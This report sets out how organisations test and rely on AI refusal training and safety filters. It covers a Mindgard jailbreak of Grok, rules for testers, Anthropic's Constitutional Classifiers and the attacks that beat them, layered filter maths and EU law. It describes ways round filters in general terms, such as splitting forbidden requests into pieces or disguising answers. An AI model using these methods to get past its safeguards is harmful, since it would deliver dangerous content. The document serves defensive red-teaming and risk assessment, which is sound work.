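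The Grok result shows why one failed attempt to repeat a finding does not refute it. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard provided a video of the jailbreak working, but that Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the same prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. A prompt that works only 10% of the time will often fail five times in a row. SpaceXAI might also have changed something between the video and the journalists' test. Mindgard could have avoided much of the confusion by reporting how many attempts it made and how many succeeded.

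It is also less certain that the Grok images break their developer's rules. OpenAI's policies expressly prohibit sexual violence, while SpaceXAI warns in its terms that Grok may produce sexual or violent content in response to suggestive or coarse prompts. That warning does not clearly cover these images, because the prompt never explicitly asked for such content, but it does not forbid them either.

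### Retesting after a fix

Mindgard's experience suggests that a retest should go beyond the original prompt. A tester could send:

- the original prompt, at least 20 times, to find out whether the developer has blocked it;
- 20 small variations written before the fix, to find out whether the developer has blocked only the original wording;
- harmless requests on the same subject, to find out whether the fix also blocks legitimate use.

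The tester should then spend a fixed amount of time looking for a new jailbreak with the same effect. If the original prompt fails but half of its variations succeed, the developer has blocked that prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester should write the variations in advance, because a tester who writes them afterwards may unintentionally choose ones that support the conclusion they expect.

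The retest should also cover older versions and other ways of accessing the models. A developer may add a filter to the current model in its app but not to an older model in the API, where the original prompt would still work. The tester's first report should list every version on which the prompt worked and ask the developer what it will do about each one. The developer may decide to shut down an older version sooner than planned instead of fixing it.

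If the model is open-weight, the developer can release a corrected version, but copies that people have already downloaded will still break the rules when given the same prompt, so the tester should never publish that prompt. The tester should also privately warn the companies that host the model, because they can add filters to their own services.

### The tester's legal position

A company's terms of service are a contract with its users. A tester who breaks OpenAI's or Anthropic's ban on unauthorised testing may lose the account and could also face a legal claim. The GAO lost one of its accounts even though it was working for Congress, and a freelance journalist would have far less protection in a dispute.

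Even terms of service that do not mention safety testing can discourage it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) cites bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as examples. A company could interpret the ban on data collection to cover a script that sends several hundred test questions and saves the answers.

Software companies have partly solved this problem with bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to look for certain faults, sets rules for the search and pays for valid reports. Google paid $12 million in one year to people who found faults in its software, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI. According to the talk, testers have neither legal protection nor rewards for most faults in AI models, although OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to offer bounties.

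A bounty programme protects testers only for work within its scope. If it pays for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons in the newest model, it doesn't cover a tester who asks an older model about fraud. Older models may especially need outside testing, because a developer has less commercial reason to pay for research on a model it plans to retire.

*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting faults. Its 34 contributors include specialists in machine learning, law and security. They recommend a standard report form and rules of conduct for testers, so that developers can reproduce and rank problems more easily. They want developers to accept reports about a wide range of faults and to promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules (a legal safe harbour). They also call for a shared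 system to pass reports on to everyone affected, since one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

Mindgard's case shows how a shared system could help. OpenAI heard about the altered prompt in May, and on 11 June Mindgard found that it worked on Grok. If OpenAI or Mindgard had sent the first report to other makers of image generators, SpaceXAI could have checked Grok several weeks earlier. But sharing reports widely increases the risk of a leak, so the system would have to limit who could see the working prompts.

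The safe harbour in Stanford CRFM's summary would commit a provider not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement. The company could still act against someone who posed as a tester to get dangerous instructions. But it would also write the rules, and a company that disliked criticism could write them narrowly. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has long argued for similar protection for researchers and journalists who study online platforms in the public interest.

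Developers have adopted only part of this. Bounties have given some testers permission and payment, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still require other testers to get permission before trying to bypass a safeguard. OpenAI's policies have prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" since at least October 2025.

Asking the developer for permission can affect the test, because a developer that knows the tester's account can watch it or treat it differently. A tester can reduce this risk by asking for permission to test over several months, without naming the accounts or the dates. The agreement should be in writing, cover older versions as well as current ones, and leave the tester free to publish the results after a fixed period. A developer that insists on approving the results could keep the public from learning about a failure.

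A developer's permission does not protect a tester from criminal law. Some images are illegal to make or possess, whatever the reason. Mindgard decided not to investigate its ChatGPT finding further because of what its tests had already produced. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that more testing would probably produce material that "will trigger police at your door". A tester working on such subjects needs legal advice before sending the first request and a rule for when to stop.

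## Deciding how far to rely on a vendor's refusal training

An organisation that builds on another company's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can choose which version to use, how to access it and what safeguards to add. For example, a pharmacy chain might want a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. Its vendor may be the model's developer or a cloud company that resells the model. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the chain has to decide whether those refusals are enough.

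### Decide which harms matter

The pharmacy chain should first consider what could go wrong in its own service. A customer in distress might ask how to overdose, or someone might want help forging a prescription. Help with biological weapons would be far worse, but vendors defend against that best, and few people would go to a pharmacy's chat window for it.

For some uses, refusal training is enough. Suppose a company uses a model to copy totals from invoices into a spreadsheet. Only the accounts team can reach the model, and the software throws away any output that isn't a number. Someone could hide a jailbreak in an invoice, but any forbidden text it produced would never reach a reader. The jailbreak might still cause a wrong total, but a filter for forbidden content wouldn't catch that either.

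A filter could also hold up legitimate invoices. If it wrongly blocked 0.38% of requests and the company processed 20,000 invoices a month, 76 would get stuck each month, possibly without a single attack to stop. Much the same applies to a writing assistant that only a company's own staff can use, because they could find most forbidden material with a search engine and their employer knows who they are.

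The case for relying on a vendor's refusal training is weaker once the public can reach the model. A hotel's chatbot may exist only to answer questions about check-in times, but a stranger can ask it for anything the model is able to write. Who can send requests and what the model can write matter more than the subject the organisation intended.

### Identify the version and its fallback

A safety assessment describes one version, accessed by one route, with the filters that were running at the time. Franco's results in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* show how little of an assessment may carry over to another version. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording got harmful answers to 15.7% of requests about fraud and other crime. A bank that approved Fable 5 and then moved to 5.1 without testing it could have missed that. In privacy tests, attacks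 failed more than 94% of the time against each of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the choice between them would have mattered less to an organisation worried only about privacy.

The organisation may also be relying on a second model it did not choose. Fable 5's fallback was Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 by August. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells API customers to set up the fallback themselves. The pharmacy chain should therefore test the fallback model too, and record which model wrote each answer.

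### Check which safeguards cover that route

A vendor may advertise strong filters that don't cover the harm an organisation is worried about. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only. Fable 5's filters cover offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Neither set is designed to catch a customer's question about how to overdose on a common painkiller, so the pharmacy chain would rely mainly on the model's trained refusals for one of its most serious risks.

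Older models can have looser filters even on subjects the vendor takes seriously. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic describes the biology safeguards on its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, as "less stringent" and aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known biological weapons.

A filter can also be missing from one access route. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for contractors' conversations for 11 months. The contractors were not ordinary customers, but the case shows why a vendor's assurance that its models have filters is too vague. The organisation should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which filters run on the version and route it uses, which subjects they cover, and how much notice the vendor will give before changing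 them.

### What filters achieve

Anthropic has published detailed results for its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The name comes from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, the "constitution", which models use to generate training examples for the filters. The list might, for example, allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first system, which had one filter for requests and another that checked each answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

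Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of a model with and without filters on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, but the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

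Human attackers got past Anthropic's filters in February 2025, when the company invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week and gave participants a program that checked whether an answer was good enough.

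In an earlier, private test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a software fault. Participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. An organisation that installs a good filter should therefore also check that the surrounding software stops an answer once the filter flags it.

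Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer failed to flag it. These attacks often made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

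The researchers' main remedy was an exchange filter, which reads each answer together with the request. They then reduced the computing needed by screening all traffic with a lighter check and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. In the final system, a probe does the screening. A probe is a small calculation on the model's internal activity, so it needs almost no extra computing. Human testers attacked each system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the eight questions.

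| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live requests blocked | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is the most certain result. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small, and because the testers' questions and the models behind the filters changed between systems. Even if the final system were no better than the first design, a count as low as 1 in 198,000 would happen about 15% of the time.

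Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final system with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The final system blocked a share of live requests only about a third smaller than the first design did when the researchers ran it for this study.

No participant in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, despite more than 1,700 hours of work. But Cunningham and colleagues also had experts outside the programme attack the two-stage system without the probe, and those experts found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. An organisation should expect a good filter only to make an attack slower and more expensive. Anthropic's figures also apply only to the weapons subjects its filters cover, so the pharmacy chain cannot use them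 to judge how well a filter would catch questions about overdoses.

### Work out what a second layer adds

Suppose a model's refusals fail on 5% of attacks, and a filter tested on the same attacks misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect a combined failure rate of 0.5%. That is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no worse at catching the attacks that beat the refusals than at catching the others. In general:

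combined failure = share of attacks that beat the refusals × share of those that the filter misses

The table applies this to 1,000 attacks. In every row the refusals fail on 50 attacks and the filter misses 100.

| How the failures overlap | Attacks that beat both | Combined failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| Filter misses 40% of the attacks that beat the refusals | 20 | 2% |
| Filter misses every attack that beats the refusals | 50 | 5% |

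In the last row, the filter catches 90% of all attacks but adds no protection, because the model would have refused all of those attacks anyway.

The refusal training and the filter are likely to fail on some of the same requests. If the training for both included little or no Welsh, for example, the same request in Welsh may get past both. A persistent attacker also searches for such requests by changing the wording until one gets through.

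Filters that work in different ways overlap less in what they catch. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Two filters built from separate language models tended to rate the same exchanges as dangerous. The ratings from a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects, matched theirs less closely. Combining the probe with one of the language models stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. A business can build a probe for an open-weight model but not for a model it uses through an API, because it has no access to that model's internal activity.

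The pharmacy chain should test a filter on attacks that have already got past the model's refusals, to find out how much the filter adds. If it catches 30 out of 50, it misses 40%, whatever block rate its maker advertises. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 prompts, the equivalent miss rate was about 5% (4.4% divided by 86%), but most of those prompts used known methods, which the filter's developers could prepare for.

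Even at a combined failure rate of 0.5%, someone who tries 100 unrelated attacks has a 39% chance of at least one success, so limiting attempts per account is also worthwhile.

### Add what is missing

Narrowing what the service does is often the cheapest safeguard. The pharmacy chain could let the assistant answer only questions about products it sells, and send anything about dangerous doses to a pharmacist. Filtering out questions that aren't about the chain's products is easier than recognising every kind of harm, although people can fool that filter too.

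The chain could run its own filter for the remaining risks. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models apply a written policy to each request or answer, so the chain could describe the overdose questions it wants to catch and change the description later without retraining the model.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, reports that the main objection to these filters is that attackers can download them too. An attacker can privately test hundreds of thousands of prompts on a copy and use only the ones that pass. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune that releasing the filters would make bypasses easier to develop. A company that installs a filter and assumes the problem is solved may also become less careful.

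Others thought the release worthwhile. Robert Trager of Oxford University said his group had accidentally found a method that beat every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He argued that since determined attackers will succeed anyway, it is useful to have tools that stop less determined people. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected openness to produce stronger defences in the long run.

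Trager's argument is more persuasive for the pharmacy chain, because a customer in distress who asks about overdoses is unlikely to have spent a week attacking a copy of the filter. A service that expects skilled attackers should assume they have done so, and should not estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the filter's advertised miss rate by the model's failure rate.

Someone also has to review the requests the filter flags. Suppose the chain gets a million requests a month, including 100 attacks, and its filter catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless requests. Staff would see about 590 flagged requests, and about 15% of them would be real attacks. If nobody has time to read them, the chain will miss a person who tries 40 different wordings in one evening.

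Vendors can do some of this monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service, planned for autumn 2026, that looks for signs of serious misuse across many sessions and accounts, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyberattacks. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The announcement doesn't mention self-harm, so the pharmacy chain would still need its own monitoring for that.

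### Treat open-weight models separately

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can put filters around it. These will work for the organisation's own users, who can reach the model only through its service, but the organisation has to supply all the filters itself. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's own products.

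Those filters don't cover copies of the model that other people run, and those people can also train the refusals away. Removing hazardous material from the training text is the safeguard most likely to survive in those copies, because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model never learned.

AISI described early evidence that removing certain training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while leaving harmless ones intact, but said it was still unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. OpenAI's retrained copy of gpt-oss stayed below the "High" threshold in testing, which is encouraging, but OpenAI published no results for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. The published results therefore don't show how much the filtering contributed. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the retrained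 copy. Filtering one model's data protects the public less when people can download another of similar ability.

Data removal also works better against some harms than others. Growing a dangerous virus takes specialised knowledge that a developer can try to leave out of the training data, whereas writing a convincing fraudulent email takes little more than the ability to write a good email. A user can also put missing knowledge back by training the model on it, pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine.

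### Decide when to test again

Staying on one version of a model does not guarantee the same behaviour, because the vendor can change the filters around it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The filter still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology, so a pharmacy's questions about poisonous doses might have gone to a different model from its questions about blood tests.

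The pharmacy chain could keep a set of 100 forbidden and 100 harmless requests and run it every week, with the vendor's permission. This would not find new jailbreaks, but it would quickly show that something had changed. The chain should repeat its full test, including adaptive attacks, when:

- the vendor changes the version, the filters or the fallback model;
- the chain changes the system prompt, fine-tunes the model or connects it to a new tool;
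- someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the version it uses;
- six months have passed without any of these.

Some published jailbreaks are more urgent than others. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it. Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks, but the pharmacy chain could use the same criteria. It would need to respond the same day to a widely shared prompt that gets overdose instructions on the first try, but a jailbreak that takes an expert a week and produces only what is printed on the packet could wait for the next scheduled test.

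### Stay on a fixed version or upgrade

The main reason to keep an older version is that the organisation's staff know its common mistakes and the organisation's own safety tests still apply. But the version's defences become outdated, which is the main reason to switch.

Boston 25 News reports that all but one of the misuse cases Anthropic described for December 2025 to August 2026 involved models older than the Fable and Mythos generation. Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had to use older models for most of that period, and the count doesn't show that they prefer them.

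An upgrade brings newer defences and possibly new weaknesses, as Fable 5.1 showed. The pharmacy chain should compare the versions on the harms it listed at the start instead of on an overall score. Suppose large tests find that attacks on the old version obtain overdose instructions 3% of the time and prescription fraud advice 12% of the time, while the new version's rates are 6% and 4%. The average falls from 7.5% to 5%, but the rate for overdose instructions, the more serious failure, doubles. The chain could keep the old version for now, or upgrade and add a filter for overdose questions.

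A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, so failure rates alone don't show which model is safer. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, but had judged its 2025 models far less capable of this. A newer model that breaks the rules half as often is not necessarily safer if its worst answers are much more useful to an attacker. The difference in capability hardly matters for overdose instructions, since an old model's answer could be just as deadly.

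A public service should normally upgrade once the new version has done at least as well as the old one in fresh tests on the harms that matter, and should leave enough time to do so before the vendor retires the old one. A service with little to lose from a jailbreak, such as the invoice tool, can reasonably stay on its current version until the vendor announces a shutdown. If someone finds a serious gap in the current version, the organisation should first add a filter or switch off the affected feature, because a rushed upgrade could fix that gap but introduce problems no one has found yet.

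It also helps to keep a second version tested and ready. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it couldn't check their nationality quickly enough. Access returned on 1 July. A business that had moved everything to Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model on 12 June, even if it hadn't tested one.

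Customers also cannot count on a better version arriving soon. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend a six-week delay to its next model if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

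### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and to tell businesses that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

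In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment. But according to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for breaching those duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

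The 2027 deadline will come too late to affect some old versions, including the last GPT-4o versions, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027, more than six months earlier. The gpt-oss models came out three days after the 2025 cut-off date, so they do not get the extra time. None of these duties sets a maximum attack success rate, so a vendor can comply with them even if its model still has gaps in its refusals.

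Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also prohibited certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A business that sells an image app under its own name will normally count as its provider, even if another company made the model.

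The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with filters, data cleaning and systems for detecting abuse. It describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Because the state of the art advances, safeguards that are adequate for an image model today may not be in two years. Providers must also correct reported misuse, which is difficult if they rely only on refusals trained into fixed weights.

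The United States has no equivalent federal law. Bills on the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had passed. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to some new models and their safeguards. It wants binding rules for all leading developers, but the shared standard it is working on is voluntary. So an American business that wants notice of filter changes, or test results for the exact version it uses, has to get them written into its contract.
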